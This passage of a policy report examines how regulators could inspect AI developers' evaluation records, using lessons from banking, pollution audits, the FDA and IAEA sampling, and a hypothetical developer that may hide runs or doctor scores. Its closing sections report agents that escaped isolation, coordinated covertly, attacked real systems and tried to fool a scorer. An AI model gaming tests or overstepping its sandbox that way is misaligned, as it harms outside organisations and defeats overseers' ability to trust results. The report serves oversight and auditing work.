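
The results also depend on the question and on what data a reviewer already holds. A bank's quarterly report can be untrue and still show that the bank is weak. Banks that later raised their provisions reported an average return on assets of 0.67% before any corrections, compared with 1.21% for the rest. A supervisor at a desk could see that these banks were in worse condition than others, but someone usually had to look at the loans to learn that their losses were larger than they had reported.

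Remote analysis can also lead banks to correct their figures when a supervisor has detailed data and acts on it. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) studied actions that Brazil's central bank took as a result of its supervisory software. The banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and became stricter about lending to weak firms. The study does not show that remote analysis finds as much as an inspector would.

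Finally, some of the benefit of a visit comes from the inspectors' power to enforce what they find. Italian inspectors could order a bank to reclassify a loan, the Californian inspectors could issue fines, and the euro-area inspections ended in binding measures. A regulator that can visit but not enforce its findings should not expect effects as large.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

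AI developers have a motive to report low scores. A score below the threshold lets Northfield avoid the extra safeguards, much as a weak bank avoids restrictions by reporting smaller losses. The motive is strongest when a score is close to a threshold, and weaker when the developer has already accepted the stricter treatment, as OpenAI did by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

How often developers act on this motive is unknown. Gunther and Moore could count corrections because examiners had visited thousands of banks. No regulator appears to have compared developers' published scores with their raw test records on a similar scale. Developers also make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did when it discovered its three incidents late. A regulator should therefore expect some deficiencies of the kind monitors found in clinical trials.

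Regulators mostly lack good outside data on AI developers. Banks file the same figures in the same format every quarter, and Cole and Gunther could test those figures against hundreds of bank failures. Developers run different tests, change them between models and describe them in their own words. Regulators have no record of past disasters to show which scores predict harm, and inspectors have not spent years correcting developers' figures, as they had with banks. The off-site model's success with banks is therefore a poor guide to what an AI regulator could achieve by reading reports.

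The 59% from START doesn't apply here either. The trial's central staff received data on every patient, whereas a model report needs to contain only five random samples from each relevant evaluation. An official who relied on the report alone would probably detect a smaller share of the problems. One who also obtained full transcripts under Article 91 might do as well as the trial's central staff, or better, but nobody has measured this.

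AI regulators with access to a model can rerun a test remotely, while bank examiners can't make a loan again to see whether the borrower repays. For questions about what the model can do, a visit may therefore add less than it does in banking. But Northfield could still know about a run it left out, much as a bank can know more about its loans than it has reported.

It is also unknown whether visits would change developers' conduct. Northfield might respond to an inspection by keeping better logs and requiring a second person to approve changes to scores, much as the Italian banks responded by hiring more control staff. It might also put less in writing. The effect would depend partly on what officials could do with their findings. Under present law, EU officials can't enter premises simply to check a model's tests, so the banking results are an optimistic guide to what visits would achieve.

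Findings about AI may become outdated at least as quickly as bank ratings. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and by June METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials can infer little about the next model's scores from a conclusion about one model's test records. What they learn about the developer's record-keeping, or about who can overrule a score, should remain useful for longer, unless the team reorganises.

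### Finding out whether visits work

An AI regulator could not repeat the banking studies by comparing companies. If visits to developers made as much difference as early examinations did in Gunther and Moore's data (corrections in 2.69% of cases instead of 0.72%), the regulator would need about 670 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At most a few dozen companies build the models these laws are about.

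TEMPER's method is more practical because it counts problems at each site visited. Before visiting a developer, officials would list every deficiency they had found from documents and remote tests. After the visit, they would count only the important findings that were not on the list. If they also visited some developers whose reports had raised no concerns, they could learn whether desk review was a good way to choose which developers to visit. Each developer has many test runs, so even a few visits could yield a useful number of observations, though runs at one company are likely to share the same faults.

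Until such figures exist, officials have to decide case by case, starting with the question they still need to answer. A visit will probably add little if they only doubt the reported 15%, which they can mostly check remotely. It is likely to add more if they suspect an unreported run, because Northfield would then have a strong motive to stay silent and hold almost all the evidence. Under the same conditions, visits to banks uncovered losses that were missing from regular reports.

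## Choosing the inspector, the timing and the notice given

A regulator that decides on a visit must choose who will inspect, which developer and tests to examine, and how much notice to give. Experiments with Indian factories and Danish hospitals provide some evidence on these choices, as does the long record of inspecting financial auditors.

### When the factory hires its own auditor

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory picks and pays an audit firm, which measures emissions on three visits a year and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the factory can't choose its auditor.

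The existing rules required audit teams to have qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

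The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeated ones.

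Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust from boilers. When the engineers repeated those readings, 59% were over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

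The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the change did not come merely from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their emissions, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. Repeat visits would be a weak check if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would continue to attract business.

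### How Illinois compares

The table compares the yearly audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The developer |
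| Who repeats the auditor's checks | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | No routine repeat described |
| Whether accuracy affects pay | No | Yes, in the second year | No such rule described |

Illinois has much the same arrangement as Gujarat's ordinary system, but its audits won't necessarily be as unreliable. Gujarat's regulator hardly used the audit reports because it did not trust them. In Illinois, developers must publish a redacted report. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must be independent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

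Reputation may help too. Homewood and colleagues point out that companies tend to seek auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. But auditors also want to keep large clients, especially when there are few of them, and a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. An auditor that also sells a developer consulting or model evaluations has a further conflict of interest. If Northfield's auditor had helped design the 40 hacking tasks, for instance, it would be reviewing its own work.

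Random assignment would be harder in AI because few firms are fully qualified. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on compliance review experience and low on AI knowledge, and give specialist evaluators such as METR the opposite ratings. They suggest that the two kinds of firm could work together. A regulator could form such teams and assign them to developers, excluding any firm with a conflict of interest. Even if there were only three teams, Northfield could not pick the most lenient one.

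A central pool would be easier to set up. The Illinois emergency management agency may already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, as Levi and colleagues note. Lawmakers could extend that charge to cover the auditors' fees.

The rate of repeat checks would need to be higher for AI audits than in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified reports on ten factories, and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one visit would be 89%. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would face only a 36% chance. With so few audits, a regulator could recheck part of every one, perhaps by having a second team rescore a random fifth of the transcripts. Disagreements would be easier to interpret than in factory audits, because a factory's emissions can change between visits while a transcript stays the same.

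### Inspecting the auditors

American financial auditing uses a different remedy. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors' work. It makes yearly visits to audit firms with at least 100 listed clients and visits smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked and concluded, and question the team that did the audit. They put possible deficiencies to the firm in writing, and the firm replies.

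The main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that this share rose at the four largest firms from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives a figure of 8% for 2025, with Deloitte and EY at 5% each, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton.

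These rates don't measure how many company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors have no direct access to the client's managers or books and see only what the auditor kept and what the client has made public. If AI regulators inspected auditors in the same way, they might find that Northfield's auditor never asked for the job scheduler's records. That would be a deficiency in the audit, but the inspectors still wouldn't know whether a run was missing.

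It is also unclear whether the recent fall reflects better audits. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts it in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that the 2025 rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, across 64 audits, which is very unlikely to be chance. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

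Firms can contest a draft finding with the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review the final report, and almost all of this happens in private. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings, but he admits this is speculation. He finds it even more speculative that all four firms suddenly improved. The PCAOB has long warned that its results may not be comparable from year to year, because the mix of audits changes.

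An AI regulator that published a similar rate would have the same problem. If the share of developers with deficiencies fell after a change of government, readers could not tell whether testing had improved or inspectors had become more lenient. The regulator could help them judge by publishing how it chose what to inspect and how many draft findings it dropped after the developer objected.

Public inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Kramer notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and that neither body has said whether the two officials stepped aside from decisions about EY's report. AI regulators will also hire from the few companies they supervise, since those companies employ many of the people who understand the tests.

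### Random visits or the regulator's own choice

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested how a regulator should choose which factories to inspect. Working with an Indian environmental regulator, they doubled the inspection rate at a group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves.

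When officials could choose which factories to inspect, they focused heavily on those they suspected were the worst polluters. Half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues modelled the regulator's choices and estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations that used key inputs from the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even rough suspicions were valuable.

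The PCAOB uses both methods. Of the 64 KPMG audits it inspected in 2025, it picked 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics picked the other 4. All 8 deficient audits came from the 48. Over the three inspections from 2023 to 2025, 31 of 139 risk-based picks were deficient (22%), compared with 5 of the 47 others (11%). The difference is consistent with the PCAOB being able to tell which audits are risky, but with so few deficient audits it could also be due to chance.

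Random selection also shows how common problems are where officials don't expect them, and it keeps firms from relaxing over work that looks safe. In the TEMPER study of clinical trials, monitors found major problems at most of the sites that the central data had not flagged. A regulator that visited only flagged sites would have missed these problems.

The choice of which company to inspect matters less when there are only a handful of AI developers. If a law covers ten developers and the regulator can make five visits a year, it can reach all of them within two years and return early to any that worry it. The regulator still has to choose which of the many models and test runs to examine at each company.

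Suppose Northfield carried out 600 test runs before a release, and officials can examine 30. If 5% of the runs contain a score that someone changed without recording a reason, 30 random picks have about a 79% chance of including at least one such run. But if the only problem is a single unreported run, the chance of picking it is 5%. Officials would be more likely to find that run if they started with the runs that used the most computing power, or those closest to the reported test. A few random picks would then show whether the rest of the records were in order.

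### When to visit

Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews held at fixed intervals from reviews that follow an event, and suggest a yearly review for companies that want to do more than the minimum. The arrival of a model report is an obvious event to prompt a review. If officials visited soon afterwards, the engineer would still remember why she overruled 3 successes, and fewer of the logs would have been lost. A visit before the release could also affect whether Northfield adds the extra safeguards, though officials might need to return if the team was still running tests.

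Northfield knows its own release dates, so it could predict such a visit. A fixed yearly visit is just as predictable, and the company would know that no inspection was due in the months afterwards. Officials could add visits at random. If each developer had a one-in-six chance of a visit every month, it would receive two a year on average, and the chance of another would not drop after a visit. About 11% of developers would go a whole year without one, so officials would still need to set a maximum gap between visits.

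### Announced and unannounced visits

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports on a Danish trial that compared the two kinds of visit at 23 public hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with inspectors and expected the inspection to take place in the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came on those days to 11 hospitals, but arrived about three months early at the other 12, which were chosen at random.

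The inspectors checked the hospitals against 113 indicators of quality and safety, making more than 16,000 assessments. They found shortcomings in 4.0% of assessments at the hospitals inspected without notice and 3.5% at those given notice. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

The trial is weak evidence that notice makes no difference. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them in deciding whether to accredit a hospital, so managers had little reason to prepare for the announced visits. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval allows for surprise visits to find up to 2.5 percentage points more shortcomings, an increase of about 70% on a base of 3.5%. Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot that suggested more organisations would fail if inspectors gave only short notice.

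The Danish inspectors did not report trouble finding the people or records they needed on unannounced visits, and staff at the hospitals they visited this way were generally positive.

The Gujarat experiment also provides some indirect evidence about the effect of advance notice. Factories knew the dates of the audits but not of the repeat visits, half of which came within 10 days. A factory could have turned on its pollution controls for the auditor and off again afterwards. Under the reformed system, audit readings were within the limit only about 5 percentage points more often than the repeat readings, and some of that gap may have been due to dishonest reporting. Preparation for the audit seems to have had little effect, unless factories left the controls on because they knew someone might return.

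The FDA usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but has often given foreign ones weeks of notice, partly because its staff need visas and travel arrangements. After a pilot in India and China, it announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. It said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign factories as at American ones, even though the foreign factories had more time to prepare. This comparison does not show how much notice matters, because the factories differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare announced and unannounced visits to similar factories.

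### The leak of inspection lists to KPMG

A company can also benefit from learning what inspectors will examine. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to review. The information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and from one who still worked at the regulator. In 2016, KPMG had already issued its opinions on the listed audits, but the rules allowed 45 days to finish assembling the files. Staff used that time to review and improve their working papers. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in its internal training exams.

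AI developers in the EU may have a similar opportunity, because the Code of Practice lets them wait to compile some documentation until the AI Office asks for it. If Northfield learned that officials were interested in the 3 overruled successes, it could write a careful explanation of those 3 and leave the rest of the file as it was. The officials would then think the team records its decisions better than it does.

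The leak also shows the risk of staff moving between a regulator and the companies it inspects. One precaution is to draw the random part of the sample by computer on the day of the visit, so there is no list to leak.

### What a developer could tidy up

Most of what an AI inspector wants to see has already happened. A factory warned of a visit can fix a problem, such as dirty floors, before the inspector arrives. Northfield can't change how a past test went, but it can change the records of the test and what people say about it. The table shows what Northfield might do with two weeks' notice.

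| What Northfield could do | What officials might still find |
|---|---|
| Write the missing reason for overruling 3 successes | The date on which someone created the note, if the system stores it |
| Delete the run that solved 14 tasks | The scheduler entry, a backup or the cloud provider's bill |
| Rehearse the engineer's answers | Transcripts or messages that contradict them |
| Keep a critical employee away from the office | The employee's name in the run logs |
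| Restrict who can alter score files | Older logs showing who could alter them before |

Northfield could not change the report it had already sent to the AI Office, or records held by an outside evaluator or cloud provider. Deleting a run would be much riskier than leaving it out of a summary, because a deletion would be hard to explain as an oversight. Northfield's best chance of hiding the run would be to do nothing and hope that officials never asked to see the scheduler.

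Some preparation by developers is desirable. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers in Illinois run a trial audit before the first compulsory one, so they can fix any problems. If Northfield restricted access to its score files because of an upcoming visit and kept the restriction afterwards, the visit would have improved its testing. But officials would get a false picture of how the team normally worked unless they also looked at the older logs.

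Surprise visits are unlikely for now, because EU officials checking a model's tests would come by invitation and an auditor in Illinois by appointment. Officials can still withhold part of their plan. They could agree on a date with Northfield and ask for the engineers and the scheduler's administrator to be available, but name the runs they want to see only after they arrive.

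## Examining raw test records

Inspectors trace a reported result back to the files behind it, and they check the full list of runs against the report to see whether anything is missing from the report. The steps are much the same for an EU official who obtained transcripts by request, an auditor in Illinois, or an outside evaluator invited by the developer.

### What drug inspectors expect to find

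Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products and lose money when a product fails. Binding US regulations therefore require a drug laboratory's records to include "complete data derived from all tests", whether the product passed or failed. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), explains how the agency applies such rules to computerised laboratories.

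Many drug tests use chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and draws a peak for each one. An analyst can later redraw the line under a peak, which changes the peak's size and therefore the measured amount of that ingredient. Northfield's engineer had similar freedom when she decided what counted as solving a hacking task. The FDA lets laboratories reprocess data under written procedures, but they must keep every result, not just the last. A printed chart is not enough for many instruments, because a reader can't reopen it to see how the analyst processed the data.

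Inspectors also read the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record that a computer automatically makes whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a file. For a chromatography run, it should include the user's name, the date and time, the settings and any reprocessing. An audit trail is weak evidence if several people share a login, or if the analysts responsible for the results can also alter the files. The FDA objects to shared logins for anyone who can change data, and wants companies to give administrator rights to people independent of the results.

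A company may set aside a failing result only if it documents a scientifically sound reason. Even then, the original result stays in the file with the investigation that justified excluding it. The FDA also expects companies to record, investigate and justify tests that an analyst aborted. Under such rules, Northfield could still have overruled its 3 successes, but it would have had to keep the original scores together with the engineer's reasons.

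Inspectors have repeatedly found unreported trial tests. An analyst first tests the real product and labels the test a trial or an equipment check. If the product passes, the analyst runs the official test. If it fails, the analyst can try other samples until one passes. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. According to an advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), the agency's warning letters since 2014 describe "unofficial" tests, discarded results, unreported failures and disabled audit trails. The letters are evidence that the practice recurs, but not of how common it is, because the FDA sends them only to companies where it has found problems.

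Northfield's larger run could have a similar history. The engineers might have thought of it as a trial of the new computing budget rather than a result, and so left it out of the report. If the real model attempted the real tasks, an inspector should treat the run as evidence of what the model can do, whatever the engineers called it.

AI developers have a weaker duty to keep records, since the Code of Practice does not clearly require signatories to keep every transcript. An inspector may therefore find that the developer has deleted transcripts without breaking any clear rule.

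### Building the full list of runs

Officials first ask Northfield for a list of every run of the 40 hacking tasks in a stated period. The request should mention trial runs, aborted runs and runs on earlier versions of the model, so that nobody can leave them out by defining "run" narrowly.

Officials then compare the list with records that people kept for some other purpose. The job scheduler is the obvious place to start, because it records every job, whatever the score, so that engineers can share the computers. Officials can also look at cloud bills, folders of score files, and the team's messages about results. FDA inspectors similarly use shipping records to reconstruct what happened in a factory.

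Suppose the comparison gives this result, with 40 transcripts for each run:

| Run | On Northfield's list | In the scheduler | Northfield's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | The reported run, with 6 successes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Tested an earlier version of the model |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Tested an earlier version of the model |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Discarded because the target servers crashed |
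| 5 | No | Yes, with ten times the computing budget | None |

Run 5 is the one that solved 14 tasks. Officials could have read every transcript on Northfield's list without learning that run 5 existed, but they find it quickly once they have both lists.

The scheduler's records may be incomplete too. Officials can add up the computing time of the runs they know about and compare the total with what the team paid for. If the team's bills cover 5,000 processor-hours and the five runs used 3,800, Northfield has to explain the other 1,200. The explanation may be ordinary, such as idle machines, but Northfield should be able to show evidence for it.

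Numbering test runs makes it easier to notice when one is missing. The FDA suggests that drug companies issue numbered sets of blank forms and account for each form afterwards. If Northfield's software gave every run the next number in a sequence, and no one could reuse or delete a number, officials who found records for runs 16 and 18 but not 17 would know to ask about the missing run.

### Confirming records at their source

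This comparison is only as reliable as the records, and the company under inspection usually supplies them. The auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, relied too long on evidence from the company. Fortune (2020), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that between 2016 and 2018 the audit firm EY accepted screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee as evidence of money at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. According to Accounting Today's *Wirecard 'criminals' duped us, says EY auditor*, an EY auditor testified that his firm went years without asking for bank statements.

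Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. EY had documents in which the banks appeared to confirm the accounts, but when it questioned the banks' senior managers, they admitted that the documents were "spurious". Philstar (2020) reported that about €1.9 billion was missing and that both banks denied Wirecard was a client. EY had also asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of the accounts to prove that they existed, but the company kept delaying. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, denies the criminal charges against him. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026), the judge at his trial said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the overseas business behind the supposed profits was real.

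Officials at Northfield could avoid the same mistake by contacting the keeper of each record. They could get bills and transcripts directly from the cloud provider and the outside evaluator, respectively. For records that only Northfield holds, they could watch the scheduler's administrator run the search and then take the file away. They could also ask Northfield to do something that would be hard if the records were false, much as EY asked for a transfer. For example, Northfield could restore the stored version of the model and rerun one of the recorded tasks with the logged settings.

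### How many records to examine

The five runs produced 200 transcripts, and officials may not have time to read them all. Nuclear inspectors have a formula for this problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its inspectors often have to choose which of thousands of containers to test. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the sample size as

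n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

where

- n is the number of items to examine, always rounded up;
- N is the number of items on the list;
- d is the number of defective items that inspectors want to be able to detect;
- β is the chance they will accept of missing all the defective items.

Suppose officials draw n of the N transcripts at random. Each defective transcript has probability 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, so if there are d of them, the chance of missing them all is roughly (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

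Suppose 10 of Northfield's 200 transcripts are defective, perhaps because someone changed a score without recording why. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, officials set β to 0.05. The formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>) = 51.8, so they examine 52.

The formula can give a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats the selection of each defective item as independent. But when one defective item is left out of a sample of fixed size, the others are a little more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr of the IAEA found, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, that an exact calculation gives a sample that is the same size or up to three items smaller. Here the exact calculation gives 51.

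| Defective transcripts among 200 | Transcripts to examine for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 156 |
| 5 | 91 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 50 | 12 |

Sampling can reveal a widespread problem with little work, but it is likely to miss an isolated one. The number of transcripts officials need to read depends more on the share that are defective than on the total. If 5% are defective, officials need to read 52 out of 200 to have a good chance of finding a defective one, and only 60 out of 2,000.

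A clean sample does not prove that every record is sound. If officials read 52 of 200 transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 10 of the 200 are defective.

### Choosing the number of defects that matters

Officials can't know d in advance, since it is what they are trying to find out. The IAEA instead sets d to the number of containers someone would have to tamper with to obtain a significant amount of material. In one example from the manual, a plant has 12,000 containers that each hold 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. Someone would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so d is 75 and inspectors examine 470 containers.

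Officials could ask how many scoring errors would change Northfield's decision. Its framework requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 8 of 40 attempts, and Northfield reported 6 successes. If 2 successes had been wrongly marked as failures, the model would have reached the threshold. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 2 errors, officials would have to read 26 randomly chosen transcripts of the 34 marked as failures, so reading all 34 would take little more work.

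If Northfield had reported only 1 success, 7 of the other 39 scores would have to be wrong, and a sample of 14 would be enough. Officials can therefore save their reading time for results close to a threshold.

By the same reasoning, officials can learn little from the five random samples in a model report. Three of the 40 transcripts from the reported run have overruled scores. Five random samples would include at least one of these only 34% of the time, and even then the reader might not notice that a score had been overruled if the report showed only the final score.

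### Incomplete lists and missed defects

The formula applies only to items on the list. If officials had drawn their sample from Northfield's original list, none of the 160 transcripts would have come from run 5. Reading more transcripts can't make up for a missing run, so officials need to complete the list before they draw the sample.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a defect when they see one. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a container or measure its contents. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes how the IAEA compares each measurement with the reported value and investigates any difference above a set threshold. A transcript may run to hundreds of pages, and a defect in it can be hard to spot. If inspectors notice only half of the defects they meet, a sample of 52 has about a 75% chance of revealing at least one of the 10, not 95%. They would need to read 104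 transcripts to restore the 95% chance.

Officials could estimate how well their readers spot defects by including some transcripts with known defects among those under review. If the readers catch 18 of 20, officials can be fairly confident in the rest of the readers' work, provided the planted defects are about as hard to spot as real ones.

Checking one item at a time can also miss many small errors. If Northfield gave partial credit for unfinished attacks and scored every attempt slightly too low, each score might look plausible on its own. For this reason, the IAEA adds up the differences across all the items it has measured. Officials could do the same by comparing their own average score with Northfield's.

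Finally, the sample has to be random. Officials on site can draw it themselves, but those working remotely may have to rely on the developer. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to prove that the developer didn't pick the most flattering items. The developer first computes a digital fingerprint of every item and registers the list of fingerprints with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network issues a random number that neither the developer nor the auditors could have predicted, and that number determines which items the developer must reveal. The developer can't swap an item afterwards, because the replacement's fingerprint wouldn't match the registered one.

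A developer could try to get round this by registering the same data several times and publishing only the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample is 10%, a single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time. With five secret attempts, the developer would get at least one clean draw 88% of the time. Their system therefore allows only one registration under a name agreed in advance. But as they acknowledge, it can prove only that the sample was drawn fairly from the registered list, so Northfield could still register 160 transcripts and leave out the other 40.

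### Reading the transcripts and scoring them again

Officials should read each sampled transcript together with its settings, because a failed hacking attempt means little unless they know which version of the model made it, with what tools and how much computing time. The FDA makes a similar point with the number 23, which means nothing without its unit, milligrams.

Two readers can then score each transcript separately, using a written rule and without seeing Northfield's score. If the readers often disagree with each other, the rule is too vague, and a disagreement with Northfield proves little. If they agree with each other but not with Northfield, Northfield needs to explain the difference.

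The 3 overruled successes are harder to judge, because the engineer and the scoring program applied different rules. Officials would want to know whether the rule against exploiting flaws in the test environment already existed when the run began, which the dates on the files may show. They would also look for the same behaviour in the 6 attempts she left as successes. If she applied the rule to every attempt, she was probably making an honest judgement, but if she applied it to only enough attempts to bring the score below the threshold, officials have much stronger evidence of a deficiency.

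A model may fail a task because of a problem with the test, such as a server outage or an impossible task. If 12 of Northfield's 40 tasks were impossible, the model would have solved 6 of the remaining 28, or 21%. Northfield's framework counts successes out of all 40, so its 15% would still be correct, but an official would have good reason to doubt that the threshold was sensible.

### Accounting for discarded runs

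Northfield says it discarded run 4 because the target servers crashed. Choosing which runs to count can make a capable model look harmless, so officials shouldn't accept the explanation without checking it. They can look for the crash in the server logs and see how many of the 40 attempts it affected. If it affected only 5, they can still use the other 35 as evidence.

They can also check when the team decided to discard the run. The decision is more convincing if the team made it before anyone saw the score. The most revealing check may be to look for the same fault in the runs Northfield kept. If the servers also crashed during run 1 and the team still reported that run, the crash can't be the whole reason for dropping run 4.

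For run 5, officials have no explanation to test, so they would look for whoever started the job and opened the results, and for any message about leaving it out of the report. They should then be able to sort every run into three groups: those Northfield reported, those it left out for a reason the records support, and those it can't account for.

### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

Two AI cases from the summer of 2026 show what raw records can add. In the first, the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own files. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six of those runs, the earliest dating back to April.

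The transcripts revealed incidents that nobody appears to have known about. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the configuration error that connected the test machines to the internet. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The records had existed for up to three months, and Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

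The transcripts also contained the models' written reasoning, so Anthropic could describe what each model seemed to believe, whereas a list of scores would have shown only whether it completed its task. All of the models had been told that they had no internet access, and at first they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. In four of the six runs, the model continued after recognising that its target was real. In another, a newer model stopped on realising this.

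Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these runs. Because there were only 6 among 141,006, inspectors would have had to examine about 55,400 transcripts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. A sample of 52 would have given them a 0.2% chance. Searching every transcript for a specific sign of trouble, such as a connection to an outside address, is much more efficient, but the searcher has to know what to look for.

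Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. At that speed, software must have done most of the searching, but the disclosure does not describe the method or include an estimate of how many incidents the search might have missed. Three is therefore better read as a minimum. Anthropic also decided which runs could have reached the internet, and it had just learned that it had been wrong about some of them.

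Anthropic published its findings before any outside reviewer had checked the transcripts. It promised to release one transcript, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. It was discussing an independent review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to query the models. About a month later, it was still planning an independent review. Until one takes place, outsiders can't test Anthropic's judgement that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

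### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In the second case, outsiders did read the records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

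News accounts in July (e.g. Fortune, 2026) had already described the escape and the break-in. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible in this way, which anyone interpreting a score on the test would need to know.

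The investigators received these records in stages. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts it had found with a much simpler search for any agent that used the message board.

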